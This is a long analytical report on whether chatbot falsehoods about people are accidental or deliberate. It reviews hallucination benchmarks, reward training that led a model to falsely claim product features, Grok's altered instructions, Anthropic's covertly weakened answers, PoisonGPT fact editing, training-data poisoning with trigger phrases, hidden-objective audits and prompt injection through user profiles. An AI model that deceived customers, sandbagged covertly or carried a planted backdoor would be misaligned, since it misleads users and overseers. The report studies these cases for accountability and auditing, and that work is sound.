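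Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. For every 100 questions, the newer model gives two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones than o4-mini, so it scores higher if the penalty for each error is more than about 0.04 points. A developer would prefer o4-mini on these results only if it gave very little weight to false answers.

So developers partly control how often a model guesses. The two models differ in other ways too, but the *Nature* experiment described earlier supports this conclusion, because telling the newer model to guess raised its error rate to about o4-mini's. The instruction also raised its accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini scored when told to guess. The newer model had been getting fewer answers right because it declined to answer more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

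A company can't easily blame engineering limits for an error rate of 75% if its next model cuts that to 26% with little loss of accuracy. OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave also rank a wrong answer below no answer, so a test that scores both as zero departs from those rules.

But the comparison also counts against the claim that OpenAI always puts scores before truth. The company released a model that scores slightly worse on the usual measure because it admits ignorance more often, and then drew attention to the difference.

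### How far models differ now

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model has no web search and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another language model then marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

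Anyone quoting the results needs to know how the test defines its "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never abstained when it lacked the answer. Another model gets 10 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 70. Its rate is 22%, although it made twice as many false statements.

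The test also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the latest results, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Subtracting 67 from 79 gives 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. The hallucination rate is about 57%, because 12 of the 21 questions without a right answer got a wrong one.

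Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, which means at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions, and probably fewer. Carbon's rate is low partly because it answers less. Its net score is no higher than the third-placed score of 64, so it got at most about 66 questions in 100 right and must have declined or only partly answered about a third.

| Model and setting | Version of the test | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 |
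|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1, late 2026 | 79 | about 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | v1.1, late 2026 | 66 or fewer | 4% | 4 or fewer |
| GPT-5 (high) | original, November 2025 | 39 | 81% | about 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original, November 2025 | 16 | 26% | about 22 |

The improvement over the year isn't due to easier questions, since models score slightly lower on the new version than on the old one.

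Either current model could be a sensible choice. A researcher who checks every answer may prefer the one that gets more right, while a company answering questions from the public may prefer the one that makes fewer false statements. A high hallucination rate on this test is therefore poor evidence that a developer was careless. Wrong answers per 100 questions is the fairer figure, especially when comparing models that get a similar number right. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot invents crimes, because the questions are about professional knowledge.

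The net score is also flawed, because a program that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original results.

Scoreboards have also begun to change. When it launched its AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that marking without penalties for wrong answers gives models "(and the labs training them)" an incentive to attempt every question. The company now includes the test in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The October 2026 version gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on the test and 5% to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

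With those weights, guessing doesn't always raise a model's index score. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest, then makes one more guess per 100 questions, with a probability p of being right. On average, the guess adds 0.1p points for accuracy and subtracts about 0.1(1 − p) points for hallucination. It therefore raises the score only if p is above 50%, whereas any chance of being right would be enough if the score measured accuracy alone.

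Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests in the 2025 review, gives no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis now uses a multiple-choice version of the test, with an option to decline, for another ranking. Many other tests still reward only success, but the pressure to guess is weaker than it was in 2025. An accusation about a particular chatbot should be based on the scoreboards that mattered when its developer trained it.

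### What raters reward

Post-training rewards human preferences as well as test scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that it scores highly. If raters prefer confident answers and don't check them, the chatbot learns to answer confidently.

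*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that refuse, admit uncertainty or provide little information, and that they often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one full of hedges. The argument is conceptual and relies on earlier studies, so the paper doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

*Machine Bullshit* tested two small Llama models from Meta as shopping assistants, both before and after training that rewarded them for the customer's immediate satisfaction. The customer wanted a feature, such as a particular screen resolution, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it.

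Before that training, when Llama 3 8B had no information about the feature, it told the customer 20.9% of the time that the product had it. Afterwards, it did so 84.5% of the time. When the model had information that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of answers getting the top mark.

The researchers also tested whether the training had made the model worse at recognizing the truth or less likely to report it. Their Bullshit Index compares the probability that the model assigns to a claim in a multiple-choice question with whether it makes that claim to the customer. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. A score of 0 means that the model's claims follow its estimates perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and a score of 1 means that the two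 are uncorrelated. The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after the training. The researchers conclude that the training affected how reliably the model reported the truth more than its ability to recognize it.

This is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can produce false statements, but it doesn't show how much such rewards contribute to errors in commercial chatbots. The models were small, and the shop setting rewarded them unusually directly for pleasing users. On two broader sets of questions, the kinds of misleading language the researchers counted became only about 4% to 10% more frequent.

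Later work complicates the claim that raters dislike doubt. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used set of ratings by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to" and its variants occurred 381 times in the preferred answers and 206 times in the rejected ones.

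Given that result, nobody can assume that a chatbot's developer rewarded a confident tone without finding out who or what rated the answers. The result doesn't refute *The Polite Liar*, which is about human raters. An answer that contains "appears to be" is also an answer, and a rater may prefer it to a refusal.

Developers can also tell raters what to value. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point honesty scale on which a confident but entirely wrong answer gets 1 and "I don't know" gets 3. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* recommends simulating what happens after the conversation before anyone rates it. A customer who has just found out that the television lacks the promised feature is unlikely to rate the assistant highly. The page reports that this approach drastically reduced the problem.

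In a lawsuit, the instructions to raters would therefore be worth requesting, because they show what the company wanted raters to reward. They might, for example, tell raters to reward a complete answer without mentioning accuracy.

### What customers reward

Developers may also expect to lose customers if their chatbots admit ignorance. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2 and a fellow at Harvard Business School, said in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that chatbots could show how confident they are, but developers have no real incentive to add this: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." An interviewee in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) said that developers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth.

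Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the argument more fully in The Conversation in September 2025, in response to OpenAI's paper. Xing suggested that if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave. Estimating confidence would also raise costs, because the model has to consider several possible answers to each question. The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment, for example, runs the model three times per question instead of once. Xing accepted that the extra expense makes sense where errors have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis.

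The argument about cost is sound, although falling prices for computing could weaken it. The prediction about users is more speculative. A model that declines half the questions on a hard trivia test wouldn't necessarily decline half of what customers ask, and models need to abstain less as they learn more.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people responded sensibly to well-placed doubt when deciding whether to accept an AI partner's answers. When the researchers added hedges only to answers they knew were wrong, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right answers went from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change.

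The result was much less encouraging when the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. Of 42 hedges, 13 were on right answers. Acceptance fell by an estimated 18 points for right answers, about as much as for hedged wrong ones (16 points), but none of the effects on acceptance was statistically significant. A developer might have an honest reason for limiting hedges, since badly placed ones could put people off good answers. But the experiment measured whether people accepted answers, not whether they would stop using the product.

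Some buyers clearly want reliability, and a model that presents guesses as facts is a worse product for a company selling to law firms. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs. In the current version, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

Price is weaker evidence. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, the model with the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience is the most expensive of the 73 compared, at $26.54 per Intelligence Index task. It takes 44 minutes per task, against a median of about 13. Anthropic evidently expects some customers to accept the price and the wait. But they may be paying for its programming or other abilities, and the price doesn't show how many people buy it.

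The commercial incentive to guess depends on the product. A free chatbot for the general public may lose users if it declines to answer, whereas lawyers may abandon a research tool that guesses. Anyone arguing that a company profited from confident errors needs to first identify which customers it was trying to win.

### From incentive to intent

Even a strong incentive to guess isn't an incentive to state falsehoods, because a developer who rewards accuracy wants every guess to be right.

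One way to test whether a plan was meant to produce a bad result is to ask whether it would still have worked without that result. If a courier company pays its drivers by the parcel, its managers can foresee that some will speed. But the managers would have everything they wanted if the drivers delivered just as many parcels within the speed limit, so speeding is a side effect of the pay scheme, not its purpose. False answers are usually a similar side effect of pursuing high test scores and user ratings.

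The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* is a harder case. When it has information that a feature is missing and tells the customer the opposite, the falsehood itself pleases the customer. If a real company noticed its sales chatbot doing this and let it continue because sales went up, the company would be using false statements to sell more, and that would be intent. The accuser would still need evidence that somebody at the company noticed the false statements and chose to let them continue.

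General knowledge that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't meet the standard for intent suggested in the commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement treats a harm as intended, even if it wasn't the defendant's purpose, when the defendant knew it was substantially certain to follow. A developer whose model gets most hard questions wrong can be nearly certain that it will tell somebody something false. But carmakers are just as certain that some of their cars will be in fatal crashes, and nobody concludes that they intend to kill. The commentary therefore suggests limiting the rule to cases where the defendant knows that the harm will fall on a particular person or a small group.

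Incentives also don't help prove that someone planted a falsehood about a particular person. A test that rewards guessing does so on every subject, so a chatbot is rewarded no more for falsely accusing a senator of a crime than for making up a stranger's birthday.

Recklessness is easier to argue because it doesn't require anyone to want the falsehoods. An accuser could argue it if a developer knew its rewards were producing seriously harmful falsehoods, had a practical way to reduce them, and carried on anyway.

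In September 2025, OpenAI wrote on its website that accuracy-only scoreboards were "motivating developers to build models that guess", so it can't claim ignorance of the general effect after that date. But by then it had released a model that abstained far more often, and seriously trying to correct a known problem is evidence against recklessness. The article provides little evidence of what other companies knew. And an employee who has seen a high error rate on trivia hasn't necessarily realised that the model will accuse real people of crimes.

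The best evidence would be a record of a decision, such as a company comparing two versions of a chatbot, seeing that one makes far fewer false statements about people, and releasing the other because users rated it more highly. OpenAI's release of an overly flattering GPT-4o update is a documented case in which user ratings may have outweighed a warning. A bonus tied to user growth is much weaker evidence, since most software companies want more users.

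## Recognising deliberate interference with answers

Rewards for guessing lead to errors on every subject, while deliberate interference usually has a narrower effect. The best-known documented cases of interference involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on Musk's social network X when users tag it. On three occasions in 2025, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's instructions had altered its answers.

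### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users found it by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation and reading the reasoning behind its answer, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved.

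xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, so the restriction was brief, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. When Nolan's magazine, Fortune, put similar questions to Grok, it answered that Musk does amplify disinformation. The instruction seems to have suppressed an answer that the model would otherwise have given.

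This is the clearest evidence of intent in the three Grok cases, because the instruction names two people and tells the model to leave out evidence against them. But the wording doesn't show who wanted it there. xAI says the intent was one employee's and not the company's, and xAI is the only source for that claim.

The second change came at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours that day. It did so in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about the same subject. She told the Associated Press (in Newsday, 2025) that somebody had evidently "hard-coded" the response.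 Chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points.

The replies appeared to have stopped by the next day. That evening xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from editing them without review.

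Musk had been making similar claims about South Africa that week, which suggests a motive but isn't evidence that he ordered the change. The replies were less one-sided than the headlines implied. One that Czopek quotes described the claim as "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined". The interference was obvious because the subject had nothing to do with the questions, but someone looking only for an outright lie could have missed it.

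The third case is harder to interpret because two changes came within days of each other. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate (Fortune, 2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code gave Grok old instructions that xAI had discarded. The next day Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

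The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company said the old instructions had returned because of an "unintended action".

xAI blamed the old instructions, not the ones it had published days earlier. It said it had run ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see which part causes an effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines that xAI identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI,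 these lines led Grok to reinforce hateful posts in the same conversation when it should have refused to go along with them.

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. If xAI's account is right, someone once wrote them to make the chatbot blunt and entertaining, and somebody else later restored them by mistake. That would rule out a plan to spread antisemitism, but the company could still have been reckless or negligent in telling a chatbot to imitate the tone of whatever people post on X.

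Outsiders have reason to be cautious about xAI's explanation, because only xAI could run the tests and an accidental update was less embarrassing than a deliberate choice. Musk's account was also somewhat different. xAI said the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had failed because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). Both could be partly right, because an instruction can bring out material that the model learned in training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, the journalism organisation that owns Czopek's outlet, PolitiFact, noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X and that changing one sentence in a prompt can transform a chatbot's answers.

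### When a deliberate change has unintended results

Google's trouble with Gemini in February 2024 is a useful comparison because the company acknowledged adjusting the product but denied wanting the result. Three weeks after Google launched a feature for generating images of people, users began posting its pictures of the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google paused the feature within about a day of the complaints spreading.

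Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for instance, wouldn't always produce players of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that this "wasn't what we intended".

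That explanation is plausible. Showing a variety of people is a sensible default for an unspecified crowd of football players, but it gives absurd results for eighteenth-century American politicians. Google made the adjustment deliberately, but that doesn't prove it intended the inaccuracy, and it probably didn't, since it gained nothing from the absurd results.

Carelessness is much easier to argue here, since a few requests for well-known historical scenes would have exposed the problem before launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more adversarial testing, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

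### When the restriction is policy

Chinese law requires developers to restrict chatbots' political answers. Interim rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

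Such a refusal is clearly deliberate, even without internal emails to prove it. Some of the restriction is in DeepSeek's R1 model itself, as well as in a filter on the company's website. When the American company Perplexity released its own version of R1 in 2025, it trained the model further to remove the political restrictions.

But Chinese law can explain a model's answers only on subjects the law covers. If a Chinese model invents a birthday for an obscure poet, the ordinary explanations for hallucination apply. The rules also don't dictate each sentence, so a developer may choose whether the model refuses a question, changes the subject or repeats the official position. If the official position is false, having the model repeat it is a deliberate falsehood, while a refusal withholds information.

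In June 2026, Anthropic briefly hid a restriction on its new model, Claude Fable 5, from users. The model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

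Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the release on 9 June and accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. By the next day Anthropic had apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and agreed to make the restriction visible. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), such requests in the company's own apps go to a less capable model, and the user receives a notice. Outside developers who connect their software to the model get a refusal with a reason by default.

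The policy was deliberate and covert, but it was meant to give less help, not to make anyone believe something false. How the restriction worked is still relevant to a dispute about planted falsehoods. Willison (2026) preserved a passage of the original document that lists the methods as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals, and light additional training. Only the first involves written instructions. Anthropic also reported that early prototypes, which it didn't launch in that form, caused repeated reasoning failures. To a user, such a failure would look like an ordinary mistake.

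### A falsehood stored in the model

Someone can also plant a claim in the model itself, without touching the system prompt. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated this with the freely available model GPT-J-6B. *PoisonGPT* describes how they used a published editing technique to change one stored association, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Other answers stayed the same. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from the original developer's.

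Huynh and Hardouin reported that the altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, because a test about toxic language would not be expected to detect a changed fact about the Moon. Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting a product for tracing where models come from, and a press report in the AI Incident Database called the project both a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt".

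The demonstration shows that a model can consistently output one chosen falsehood while otherwise seeming normal. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* treats such "fact injection" as a serious threat to the reliability of language models. Anyone who has the original model file can compare it with the altered one and see that they differ. With a commercial chatbot, usually only the company has earlier versions to compare.

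Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find an objective that a developer deliberately trained into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to favour whatever its reward model would overrate, even when users wouldn't want it. They then asked four teams who didn't know about this objective to investigate the model. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and didn't find it.

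This suggests that a court that can order a company to open its files has a much better chance of finding deliberate interference than a journalist with an ordinary account. But four teams are a very small sample, and they knew there was something to find. The hidden objective also affected many kinds of answer. A single false sentence about one person would be much harder to find unless auditors already knew which person to ask about.

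### Interference by outsiders

People other than the developer can also plant falsehoods in a chatbot's answers. In August 2026, X users got Grok to accuse Musk falsely of a serious crime and to call for his killing. They had put the claims in their own X profiles, and Grok repeated them, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites the news site Futurism. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) uses the term "prompt injection", which means placing claims or commands in text that a chatbot will read while preparing an answer.

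xAI is very unlikely to have planted an accusation against its own owner. But if the target had been one of Musk's critics, many people would have assumed that the company was responsible. Before accusing a developer, it's therefore worth checking what the chatbot was reading when it answered, including user profiles, earlier posts in the conversation and web pages.

Propagandists can try something similar on a much larger scale by filling the web with articles. The Pravda network, a group of websites, republishes Russian state propaganda in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and NewsGuard concluded that the network was succeeding in influencing them.

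Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study of four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Those references tended to appear when a question was so narrow that few reliable sources covered it. Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard included leading questions and some that imitated a person trying to produce propaganda. Such questions fairly test how a chatbot performs under pressure, but the results are a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

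Both results are compatible with a deliberate campaign, since the network's operators can intend to mislead chatbots whether or not they succeed, but neither is evidence that the chatbots' developers wanted the falsehoods. If a chatbot cites a Pravda page it found through web search, the developer may be able to remove the claim by blocking the site, without changing the model.

A claim planted in a model's training text would last longer, but researchers used to assume that planting one took a fixed percentage of the text. For large models, that would be an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training.

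The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the training text. Each document began normally, then had a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the trained model wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

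The experiment used a strange trigger phrase, which has little or no other text to compete with, and didn't test false claims about people. It therefore doesn't show that 250 blog posts could make any chatbot believe anything, though people sometimes cite it that way. A false claim about a famous person would compete with many true accounts. The obscure dentist in the earlier example might be more exposed, since so little has been written about her.

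Souly and colleagues got similar results with other behaviours. A phrase could make a model switch from English to German or, if the doctored examples were added in later training, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of doctored examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching effect. The largest models tested were small by commercial standards, and a real attacker would first have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

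### Comparing a disputed case with the documented ones

Five features recur in the clearest cases, though few cases have all five. The strange answers concern one topic, lean in one direction and start suddenly. Somebody has changed an instruction or file, and the strange answers stop when the change is reversed.

| Case | One topic, one direction | Sudden start | Changed instruction or file | Stopped after reversal |
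|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Yes | Probably | System prompt | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | One topic, but not one clear position | Yes | System prompt | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Partly, because Grok followed the posts it answered | Yes | Old instructions restored by other code | Yes, though xAI changed other code too |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Yes | No, present from launch | Tuning | Google switched the feature off |
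| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | One topic, with weaker answers | No, present from launch | Hidden safeguards | Anthropic replaced them |
| Chinese political restrictions | Several topics, one direction | No | Training and filters, to comply with the law | Still in force |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | One fact | Only in comparison with the original | Model file | The original never had the error |

A changed instruction or file is the most valuable evidence, because the other features can all appear without deliberate interference. Suppose a local newspaper confuses the dentist with a namesake who lost her licence. A chatbot that searches the web may start repeating the error that morning and do so consistently until the newspaper publishes a correction a week later. The answers would concern one topic, lean in one direction, and start and end suddenly, even though nobody meant any harm.

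A changed instruction is evidence of deliberate interference only if it matches the falsehood. The February line about Musk and Trump did, since it was an instruction to ignore exactly the sources that were missing from Grok's answers. The July lines were about style, so someone who found them would still need to explain how they led to praise for Hitler. xAI's method of removing lines and repeating the questions is the right way to test for such a link. An independent expert should be able to do the same with a saved copy of the system, if the copy includes the old code as well as the published prompt.

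The records can disappear quickly. Grok's May replies were gone from X within about a day, and xAI removed the code responsible for the July posts. An injured person should save dated screenshots of the full conversation. A lawyer should ask the company early to preserve old versions of the prompt, the model and the training data, and the log of who changed them.

All of these features are easiest to find when someone tampers clumsily with a product already in use. Choices made in training are much harder to detect. A company could tell its raters to prefer answers that flatter its owner, or leave out news sources that criticise him. The effect would arrive with a new model, along with thousands of other changes, so no earlier version would differ in only that respect. It might be a slight shift in emphasis across many answers, with no single sentence that anyone could call planted. Investigators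 would need a statistical comparison to show that the shift exists and that it specifically affects one person or group.

Publishing system prompts doesn't solve this problem. The Decoder pointed out after the July incident that xAI had published Grok's prompts but disclosed little about its training data or methods. Records of Grok 4's reasoning showed it searching for Musk's own posts before answering questions about immigration, abortion and the Middle East. xAI said it intended to correct this in the model itself, which suggests that the behaviour didn't come only from an instruction. It could have come from a deliberate effort to match Musk's views or from the model inferring that a chatbot made by Musk's company should agree with him, and the searches alone don't show which.

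Grok has often contradicted Musk's politics, including on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Either xAI wasn't trying to control those answers or it was failing to, which is a reason not to assume that it deliberately caused other answers that look suspicious. A company's wish to influence its chatbot and the absence of a suspicious instruction are equally weak evidence about whether it caused a particular answer.

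## Testing whether the errors single out a person or group

Marsha Blackburn's letter to Google about Gemma complained of a pattern as well as a false story. Blackburn wrote that conservative leaders, candidates and commentators are the targets of a disproportionate share of the false or disparaging content that Google's AI produces. If that's true, a conservative is more likely to be falsely accused than a comparable liberal, and anyone with access to the model can check by counting the false accusations it makes about each group.

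Senator Marsha Blackburn's examples can't show whether conservatives fare worse, because she gave no figures for Democrats. *Blackburn Eviscerates Meta for Lobbying Against Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), from her office, records two answers from Gemma that she described at a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025. One falsely said that Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape, and the other falsely said that Blackburn had publicly defended him. Together with the story about the state trooper, that makes three falsehoods about two conservatives.

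Google's response didn't settle the question either. On 31 October, the company announced Gemma's removal from AI Studio "to prevent confusion", VentureBeat reported, though developers could still use the model through an API, which lets other software send it questions. The following week, Karan Bhatia suggested entering a non-partisan name. That test could show that Gemma invents stories about other people too, but not that it does so equally often.

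### Designing a fair comparison

To test a claim that a chatbot falsely accuses Republican politicians of crimes more often than Democratic ones, auditors could list 400 politicians from each party and match each Republican with a Democrat who holds a similar office and gets similar press coverage. Coverage matters because a model may guess most about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has learned little. The auditors should also match politicians on whether their work has involved criminal cases, since a former prosecutor's name appears near criminal charges far more often than a former dentist's.

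The tester then asks the same question about each person, such as "Who is [name], the state senator from [state]?" The wording identifies the person without mentioning a party or hinting at a scandal.

Each question needs a fresh conversation, with memory switched off, because chatbots adapt to their users. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in which 160 American ChatGPT users asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, just before the midterm elections. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by a small average of 0.10 standard deviations. Answers to factual questions can also vary with the user. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas (2025) gave models the same factual questions from 100 invented users with different backgrounds, and found that agreement between the answers varied by model and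 topic.

It's also better to ask about one person at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests to judge job applicants, borrowers and patients whose files differed only in the name. When the models ranked four candidates together, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any racial difference the researchers measured. When the four files were identical apart from the name, the models gave every candidate the same rank. The models usually identified such a request as a test of fairness or bias when asked afterwards what it was for. A chatbot may answer more carefully when a request looks like a test than when it looks like one from the public.

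The auditors should record the model version, the date, any system prompt, whether web search was on, and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, so the auditors should repeat the whole set of questions. They should also use the product the complaint is about, because a model reached through an API can behave differently from the chatbot built on it, which has its own instructions and search tools.

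Before collecting any answers, the auditors need to define a false accusation. One workable definition is a specific claim, unsupported by court records and news archives, that the person committed a crime or was accused of one. The records check is needed because some politicians really have faced charges. Raters applying the definition should see the answers with names and parties blanked out. The Algorithms+Elections Project did something similar by using two AI judges from different companies and giving neither one information about which answers drew on memory.

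Auditors can also test their own method. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in their data to see whether their analysis would find them. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. In an audit of accusations, auditors could similarly add some answers with invented crimes and count how many the raters catch.

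Finally, the auditors should choose one main comparison in advance. If they compare the parties on 20 unrelated offences, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### Working out whether a gap is more than luck

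Suppose the auditors ask one question about each of the 400 people in each group. The usual way to compare the two rates is to calculate z, which measures the gap against the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers with a false accusation in each group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people, and p is the share for both groups combined. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone produces a value that extreme only 5% of the time.

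If 24 answers (6.0%) about the first group and 22 (5.5%) about the second contain a false accusation, the combined share is 5.75%. The formula's denominator is then about 0.0165, and z is 0.005/0.0165, or about 0.3. A gap at least this large would appear about three times in four if the model treated both groups identically, so these results show no sign of targeting.

That doesn't prove the rates are equal. The 95% margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, so the true rate for the first group could be almost four points higher. Only a larger audit could rule that out. The result is still bad for the developer, because the chatbot falsely accused about one person in 17.

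Now suppose the counts are 60 and 24, or 15% against 6%. The combined share is 10.5%, the bottom of the formula is about 0.0217, and z is 0.09/0.0217, or about 4.2. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 30,000 audits, so the difference needs explaining. (For matched pairs, a statistician would probably prefer McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the chatbot accused one person and not the other.)

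### Why 400 answers about one person aren't enough

A politician might skip the list of names and ask 400 times about himself, then 400 times about a rival. If the counts were again 60 and 24, the formula would again give a z of 4.2. That would be good evidence that the chatbot accuses him more often than his rival, but almost no evidence about their parties, because the comparison involves only two people.

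The formula assumes that each answer is an independent observation, and answers about the same person aren't independent. If the model has mixed him up with a criminal of the same name, the mix-up will affect all 400 answers. Survey statisticians estimate how much information is left with this formula:

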